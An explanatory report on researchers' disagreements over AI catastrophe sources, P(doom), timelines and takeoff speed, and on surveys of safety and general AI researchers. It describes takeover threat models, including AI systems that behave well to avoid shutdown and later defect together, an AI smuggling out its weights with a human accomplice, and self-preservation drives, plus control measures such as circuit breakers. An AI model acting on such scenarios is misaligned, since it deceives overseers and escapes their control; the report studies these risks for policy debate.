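# How AI Researchers Disagree About the Sources of AI Risk and the Speed of Takeoff

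## What do AI researchers disagree about?

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as grave as human extinction, what would bring one about, and how much warning people would have. The debate began in the 1960s and now involves company laboratories, universities and governments. Several groups run large surveys on these questions.

AI researchers disagree about four questions: what would cause a catastrophe, how likely one is, when AI will reach roughly human ability, and how fast it will improve after that. Public debate tends to merge these questions by dividing people into those who fear AI and those who do not. Researchers can agree on one question and disagree on another. Two who both put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten may want very different laws if one is thinking of terrorists and the other of machines that escape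 control. A researcher who thinks any catastrophe very unlikely can still have a view on which kind deserves the most attention.

### What would cause a catastrophe

In the late 2010s, writers on AI policy mostly divided the dangers into misuse, where a person does harm with AI, and accidents, where the system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They cited a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash, but that engineers had disabled its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief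 executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash was an accident, but it also had what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural causes, so replacing one careless person might have changed very little.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's addition produced a three-way division that researchers still use, although those who worry about catastrophe now usually say "misalignment" instead of "accidents".

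Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells the safety researcher Paul Christiano's account of one way this could go wrong. In this scenario, developers keep the AI systems that appear to do their jobs well. Some of these systems have come to seek influence, and they behave well because that is the surest way to stay switched on and gain responsibility. Then a crisis weakens human supervision, and many of them stop behaving well at once. A misaligned takeover occurs if AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control over the world against human wishes.

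Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, a terrorist group might pay for AI help in designing a pathogen and then release it. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* argues that such groups are normally short of skilled labour because few talented people share their aims, and that AI would let them buy this labour without having to find people who do. A political form of misuse is AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize or entrench illegitimate power. A dictatorship that could predict and crush all dissent would be an example.

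Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives and institutions, without any single system or person intending it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took their main example from nuclear strategy, where deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If better data analysis lets one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state will doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire early. A war could then start even though every AI system worked as designed and no AI weapons were involved. They did not claim to know how plausible this is, but pointed to a possible precedent in the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, though historians dispute how much that mattered. Structural risk can also build slowly,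 without a crisis, as companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI because their rivals do, until people can no longer take the decisions back.

A single event can involve two of these sources of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, gives the hypothetical example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is misalignment because the system has goals its makers did not intend, but it is also misuse because the accomplice is misusing AI. Anyone who estimates the two risks separately has to assign this case to one of them or count it twice.

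Researchers also define the categories of risk differently. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. By that definition, a company head who ordered the company's own AI to help overthrow a government would arguably not be misusing it, even though this would be a clear case of AI-enabled human takeover. Shah and colleagues also separate misalignment from mistakes, in which the system lacks the information that its action will cause harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The International AI Safety Report uses different categories. A summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, lists them as malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks. Its example of a systemic risk is labour market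 disruption, which is very different from a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

Part of the disagreement over labels is about blame. One worry raised in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was that the word "accident" excuses negligent developers. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, disagreed. He wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

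### How bad, and how likely

Extinction means that every human dies. An existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even with billions of people still alive. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. They might live miserably or fairly well, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether disempowerment is an existential catastrophe if people live well. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

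Writers on the subject don't consistently distinguish human extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, presents control of the future by malign AI agents as the most discussed extinction scenario. But the steps it lists end with a future that humans would not have chosen, which could still include people. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of one well-known argument for doom, uses "dismantle humanity" to mean both disempowering people and literally taking them apart for their atoms.

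P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People quote it without saying which outcomes they include, by what date, or whether they are assuming that someone builds very powerful AI. Someone who says 5% and means extinction this century may agree on every detail with someone who says 20% and means any permanent loss of control at any time. Other gaps between estimates reflect real disagreement. AI Impacts records one general argument for a low number, which is that extinction is so rare, and the reasoning that predicts it so untested, that the reasoning should not change anyone's estimate very much.

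### When, and how fast

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work, but forecasters set the bar at different heights:

- Shah and colleagues use a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.
- A well-known series of surveys of AI researchers asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, physical tasks included.
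- Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, wants to see AI found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

Two forecasters can therefore give dates years apart while expecting much the same course of events.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Researchers call it fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. But they also find it plausible that automated research would make those inputs grow very quickly, so takeoff could be fast even if capabilities improve smoothly as inputs grow.

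Timeline and takeoff are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers make sense. The dates here are invented:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AGI in 2028, AI far beyond people in the 2040s | AGI in 2028, AI far beyond people the same year |
| **Long timeline** | AGI in 2050, AI far beyond people in the 2060s | AGI in 2050, AI far beyond people within weeks |

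Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used this grid to explain the company's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that many at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. If AGI came soon, he argued, developers would find it easier to coordinate, and there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that a new kind of AI could start using all at once. A slow takeoff would give developers time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe. He was making a claim about safety more than a forecast, and he added that even a takeoff that started slowly would probably go quickly at the end. One early reader replied that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse.

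Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, holds the opposite combination of views. He does not think that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will ever become AGI. He expects AGI to require a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, and guesses that it is "probably 5–25 years" away. But he thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, AI that outthinks people in essentially every field. He says that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly wrote, in a passage that *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes, that superintelligence might take quite a while to arrive but that the final stage might still happen swiftly.

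Experts also disagree about how AI's growing role in AI research will affect the pace of progress. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 and found no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

### How the debate developed

The idea of a runaway takeoff is usually traced to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design its own superior, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He was hopeful about this, and held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects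 a 2008 blog debate on the idea between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI able to rewrite its own code might overtake the whole world, within days by Hanson's summary. Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, but the team did not take over any part of the world, and it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He did expect an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but he thought its gains would spread across many competitors.

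Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the scenario of a fast takeoff by a single machine to many more readers. Rival scenarios followed. Christiano described catastrophes that need no sudden leap, including one in which AI systems pursue whatever people can measure. A police AI told to lower the crime rate, for instance, might make crimes harder to report, and a society run this way could decay while its statistics improved. Dafoe wrote about how AI might set off wars between states. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) continued the argument over speed in a long debate. By 2025 the single-machine scenario had become less popular among specialists. Byrnes, who still accepts much of it, complained that most safety researchers regarded it as extremely unlikely or already refuted.

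### Who gets asked, and how

Most evidence about the spread of opinion comes from asking people, so the results depend on who is asked. AI safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They know the arguments best, but most of them entered the field because they already found those arguments convincing. AI researchers at large build and study the technology, but many have given little thought to catastrophe, and those who find the subject silly may not respond to surveys. Staff at AI labs see systems that outsiders cannot, but they also earn their living from those systems. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy on questions that have since been resolved, but no one has such a record on humans losing control to AI. The groups overlap, so a safety researcher at Google DeepMind belongs to at least two.

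The form of the question also affects what the answers show. In a probability survey, respondents estimate how likely an outcome is, which makes groups easy to compare but leaves out their reasons. In a ranking question, respondents put a list of risks in order, so their answers are partly determined by whoever wrote the list. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a questionnaire for safety and governance researchers that offered five named scenarios, three of which were types of misaligned AI. Open questions let respondents name the risk themselves, but someone then has to sort the replies, and "an arms race that ends in an AI takeover" fits more than one category. Interviews bring out the reasoning, but from far fewer people.

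AI laboratories' own publications can also be misread. Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment and leave structural risks out of scope, which a reader could easily mistake for a judgment that those risks matter less. They say they exclude structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

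## Which risks do AI safety researchers put first?

AI safety researchers disagree about which risk comes first. When Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed them in 2020, respondents assigned about half of the probability to misaligned AI on average, but individual answers varied greatly. In interviews from 2023 and 2024, misaligned takeover was the most common scenario, though some interviewees rejected it. Leaders in the field who met in 2026 wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover and, on balance, slightly less on misaligned takeover.

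Few people have asked AI safety researchers which risks they put first. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists six surveys of AI experts but only two of specialists in AI safety and governance. One is the 2020 survey, and the other went to about 117 people at organisations such as OpenAI and DeepMind, of whom 44 replied. They answered two questions about how likely it was that the future would be far worse than it could have been, one where the cause was humanity doing too little technical safety research and one where it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Neither question covered misuse or war, so we cannot tell from the replies how misalignment compares with those risks.

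### Probabilities for named scenarios, 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their questionnaire to 135 prominent safety and governance researchers at organizations such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

In the main question, respondents were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened. They then gave the probability that it was each of five scenarios, or something else. Someone who answered 20% for war therefore thought that war would account for a fifth of AI catastrophes, but the answer doesn't show how likely that person thought a catastrophe was. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the same people's estimates of the overall risk ran from 0.1% to 100%, so respondents at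 opposite ends of that range could have given identical answers to the main question.

| Scenario | What happens | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence; they later fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence over the future | 16% |
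| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future | 18% |
| War | Advances in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe | 26% for war and misuse together |
| Misuse | One or more people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | (included above) |
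| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The three misalignment scenarios together accounted for 49%. "Misuse" is a very broad category that covers both terrorism and AI-enabled human takeover, which was not a separate category in 2020. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the example of billionaires becoming a permanent ruling class.

The medians were also close together, at 10% to 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". The averages are not quite consistent, because Clarke and his colleagues also reported that each of the five scenarios averaged between 15% and 18% on its own, which would put war and misuse together at 30% or more. The discrepancy may come from blank answers, since Clarke's team had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

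Most respondents considered some scenarios more likely than others, even though the average probabilities were close. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Yet 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and 64% did so for at least three. On the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more. If the field were split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the typical answer would be about 28 percentage points from the average. The actual distance was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario, which is roughly a third to two-thirds of the way from full agreement to complete polarisation.

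Respondents did not hold these opinions firmly. They rated their confidence on a scale from 0 (they had picked answers at random) to 6 (they were as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die), and the median rating was 2.

A person's job explains a little of the variation in answers. People in governance leaned towards war and misuse, and people in technical work leaned towards the misalignment scenarios. Scott Alexander, who wrote *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* after seeing the unpublished full paper, estimated the difference from its graphs at something like 10% versus 15%. He was surprised that war and misuse did not score well above the more futuristic scenarios, because he thought people could do terrible things with AI before any machine was able to take over.

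The largest single share went to "other". Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never been written up publicly. A few were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the real share for misaligned AI was probably a little above half.

The definition of a catastrophe may have made some answers harder to interpret. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. The survey's authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so clearly, but they guessed that most respondents had not thought of them.

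### Open answers, 2023–24

A list of six options may prompt people to spread their answers across all six. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Without offering a list of answers, McLean asked each expert whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how that would most likely happen. Most took the term to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

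McLean chose people for variety of opinion and background, for seniority, and for being easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available. MIRI has long been associated with the fear of takeover by misaligned AI, so its absence probably meant fewer people gave that answer.

Misaligned takeover was still the most common story. Seven of the 17 accepted it to some degree, two explicitly rejected it, and the other eight did neither. McLean did not raise every topic in every interview, so the seven are only those who held the view and thought it important enough to bring up. Someone who spent the interview on inequality, for example, might well have agreed with it if asked. The number who found misaligned takeover plausible could therefore be anywhere from seven to fifteen. Some of the seven may also have accepted the takeover story but feared another risk more.

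The other answers were varied:

- Nora Belrose gave about a 1% chance to an AI takeover and about 5% to extreme inequality that becomes permanent.
- Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems which do not reliably follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in institutions such as banks and courts.
- One interviewee worried most about people misusing openly released models, which anyone can download and run.
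- Daniel Filan described a future in which AI systems run the economy and people live in something like a wildlife preserve.

Some answers do not fit neatly into one category. Alex Turner rejected the misaligned takeover story but still thought that an AI might take over if a human told it to, and only then, which is closer to misuse or AI-enabled human takeover. Four interviewees blamed their extinction scenarios partly on recklessness at AI companies and partly on the goals of the AIs. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur.

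Four interviewees were especially uncertain. They expected any catastrophe to come from a chain of events too complicated for a simple story, and McLean often had to press interviewees for a concrete example. This uncertainty fits the low confidence and the large "other" share in 2020. Even an accurate tally of scenarios would not show that these researchers do not know what form the danger will take.

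### Where to put extra effort, 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026, ahead of that year's meeting, the organisers surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to let them publish the answers. The group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Critics have disputed how well the group represents the field.

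The organisers asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources "on the current margin" into each of several risks and fields. The scale went from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future go well rather than only prevent a catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Misaligned takeover averaged −0.14.

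That last figure is very close to zero. It would be the same if eight people had answered "less" and the other 51 had asked for no change. It also averages over a split, since respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

Even a strongly negative score would not have shown that respondents thought misaligned takeover unlikely. A question about the margin concerns the next person hired or the next million dollars, so the answer depends on how much work is already under way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder sees a 15% chance of misaligned takeover and a 5% chance of AI-enabled human takeover, and that a thousand people already work on the first problem and twenty on the second. The funder could think misaligned takeover three times as likely and still sensibly hire the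 next researcher to work on the second problem, because the twenty-first person may find important work that nobody has started, while the thousand-and-first may not.

Several respondents seem to have set priorities for reasons other than which catastrophe they thought most probable. One wrote that all the listed issues deserved far more support, so their answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted the community to put less effort into AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably handle it, whereas those same agencies were a more likely source of an authoritarian state. A third favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

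The question was also ambiguous about whether the field's total budget was fixed. Respondents who imagined the whole field growing could vote for more of everything. Those who imagined a fixed budget had to vote for less of something to offset the increases, and misaligned takeover was an obvious candidate because it has dominated the field's discussions. They could give it a −1 while still thinking it the greatest danger.

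Memos that attendees wrote for the meeting come closest to a ranking. According to the organisers' summary, attendees broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI could be as important as alignment itself and deserve much more attention. AI that works as intended could still help people to concentrate or entrench power. "Could be as important" is a weaker claim than "is more important", and it fits the survey result well.

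Respondents also chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more money and people. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. Policy work can address misalignment too, so these choices are not necessarily further evidence of a turn away from it. For instance, a law could require outside tests before a company releases a new model, and those tests might detect a misaligned system as well as one that terrorists could exploit.

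### Other recent surveys

For the fullest recent ranking of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to the study of AI risk. Many would not call themselves AI safety researchers in this report's sense. MIT's summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions risk managers from financial firms and national policymakers alongside professors and staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

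The experts considered 24 risks and estimated the chance that each would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five of the results bear directly on the sources of catastrophe:

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical safeguards |
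|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures include catastrophes that are not existential. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, so a very expensive series of cyberattacks would qualify. The figures also cover only five years, so anyone who expects AI to become capable of a takeover only in the mid-2030s has to give misaligned takeover a low probability.

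The order of the top few risks is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation, so the two overlap heavily. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction, so it includes some misuse and some of what safety researchers call misalignment. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, which is far milder than a seizure of power.

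Different experts also rated different risks, because each gave probabilities only for subjects they claimed to know. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the whole list, only 26.8% chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% chose the second, power centralisation.

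With safeguards, the estimates for competitive dynamics and misalignment fall by ten and eight points respectively, and both end up below power centralisation. In that respect, the results resemble the view from the Summit. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it. But Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether experts thought some risks were easier to reduce or whether the higher estimates had more room to fall. They also left the safeguards vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

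Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. About 9% of them, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while academics averaged 2.93. On whether advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, the safety researchers averaged 3.71, only slightly above the academics' 3.35. These answers suggest that safety researchers take misalignment seriously, but Field did not ask them to compare it with misuse or competition, so the survey doesn't show which risk they put first.

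### Have priorities changed since 2020?

The 2020 and 2026 survey results do not establish that safety researchers' main concern shifted from misaligned AI to human takeover. The first survey covered researchers at selected organisations and the second covered people at one meeting, so the difference in results could come entirely from who was surveyed. The questions also differed, since one was about probability and the other about extra resources.

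The 2026 respondents could hold the same beliefs as the 2020 respondents. If they still gave misaligned AI about half of the probability and war and misuse about a quarter, but nine-tenths of the field's effort currently went to misalignment, they would have good reason to ask for more work on human takeover. The 2020 survey also provides no baseline for AI-enabled human takeover, because it combined takeover with terrorism and every other kind of deliberate misuse.

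There is better evidence of an earlier shift away from one particular scenario. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This compares people with their own past views rather than comparing different groups, but it relies on memory. Clarke and his colleagues cautioned that respondents might find a sudden leap to superintelligence as plausible as before, but have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first. Respondents also gave the other two misalignment scenarios about a third of the probability combined, so a shift away from "Superintelligence" does not by itself show a shift away from misalignment.

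In 2020, more than five years before the Summit, researchers already gave about half of the probability to war, misuse and "other". The 2026 questionnaire listed AI-enabled human takeover separately, and most of the leaders who answered wanted more work on it. To find out whether they also think it is more likely than the 2020 respondents did, someone would have to repeat the 2020 question with comparable researchers and list human takeover as a separate option.

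## What do AI researchers at large worry about, and why?

AI researchers at large worry mainly about what people will do with AI. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of them to name the one thing that worried them most. The most common answers were malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs, while only about 3% named existential risk. A 2023 survey by AI Impacts found a broadly similar order, although many respondents also thought misaligned AI deserved serious concern. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail for putting such harms first. They see AI as a "normal technology" that people can control with ordinary safeguards.

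### The single greatest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020. They invited 99,516 authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The sample included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects, so it was much broader than the community that builds AI systems.

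One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The UCL team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, including these:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
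| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Geopolitical competition or conflict | 0.2% |

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. It is safer to count malicious use and misuse together because they are hard to separate. The UCL team counted deliberate harm as "malicious use", but it filed under "misuse" a reply that AI could do harm "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, noted in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind.

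O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term risks. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, but not that the other 97% dismiss the possibility, because they were asked for their greatest worry. Someone who sees a small chance of extinction and is certain that AI will flood social media with fakes could reasonably answer "misinformation". The 3% also excludes answers about alignment and control, which were a separate category. Together the two categories cover up to 7.4% of answers, about the same share as job losses.

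Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups differed much less over which harms to expect. When they chose from a list, both put disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime at the top.

Beliefs about AGI explain some of the variation. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The UCL team did not define AGI or give a date, so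 one respondent could have had 2030 in mind and another 2130.

### How much concern each scenario deserves

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025) reports on a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people took part. To avoid attracting only people with strong views about risk, it paid participants $50 each and described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. It also split many of the questions among random groups of respondents to keep the survey short.

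One such group, of 1,345 people, rated whether each of eleven scenarios deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easy to spread | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
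| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens inequality by favouring certain individuals | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| AI bias makes unjust situations worse | 30–71% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | 30–71% |
| People spend more time with AI and less with each other | 30–71% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | 30–71% |
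| Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | 30–71% |

Grace and colleagues report that every scenario passed 30% and that the lowest of the five highest shares was 71%, which gives the range in the last five rows. They also ranked the scenarios from most to least extreme concern, with the catastrophe caused by badly set goals seventh and the loss of human decision-making tenth.

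Some of the scenarios near the top, such as engineered viruses and authoritarian control, could lead to catastrophe. Researchers at large therefore do worry about catastrophes, but most about those that somebody causes on purpose. Grace and colleagues point out that the ratings don't show whether respondents thought a scenario especially likely or especially bad. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so the 86% may partly reflect respondents' certainty that this scenario would happen.

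Respondents could also rate every scenario as an extreme concern, whereas the UCL question made people choose. This may be why misaligned AI seems so much more worrying in one survey than in the other. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) supports that explanation. It asked respondents about computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine may sacrifice anything its instructions leave out, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and only 14% called it unimportant or not a real problem. But when they compared it with other problems in AI, 31% thought it more valuable to work on today and 30% thought it less valuable. So most of them took misalignment seriously without giving it priority. The median respondent put the chance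 of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

Other answers suggest why misalignment did not rank higher. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power, which is central to many stories of AI takeover, was the only trait the median respondent gave less than an even chance. And 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

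Smaller surveys fit this picture. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who believe that have less reason to put the dangers of AGI first. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

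Both main surveys are more than two years old, and opinion may have shifted since. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, wrote in the organization's *FAQ* on its methods that another round had taken place in 2024 and that results were coming soon. As of December 2026, AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The surveys record what researchers worry about but little about why. O'Donovan and colleagues connect their results to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral student there. The essay defends the ranking in detail, though respondents may have had other reasons for it.

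Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They do not mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Their argument does not depend on AI remaining weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had adopted their view because the model GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood the argument.

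Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than when a laboratory develops it. A model on a laboratory's servers cannot deny anyone a mortgage or overload a power grid until some organisation builds it into a product, connects it to the relevant systems and decides what it may do without approval. They expect this process to take decades in the areas that matter most, which would give companies and regulators time to find problems.

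This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a different view of how people might lose control of AI. In their account, AI systems first become more capable and then gain power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the second step, so they try to make sure that a very powerful system would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power.

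That is why they think control does not depend on solving alignment. They also reject the opposite extreme, in which a person approves every action, because the person will end up approving everything automatically or a less careful competitor will win. They list many methods between these extremes that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before its release and periodically afterwards. Circuit breakers can halt a system when it crosses a set limit. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. For example, a shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds, but let it pay out only small sums, prevent it from changing its own limits and keep a record of each payment. A fault in the agent's goals would then cost the shop some money but would not bankrupt it.

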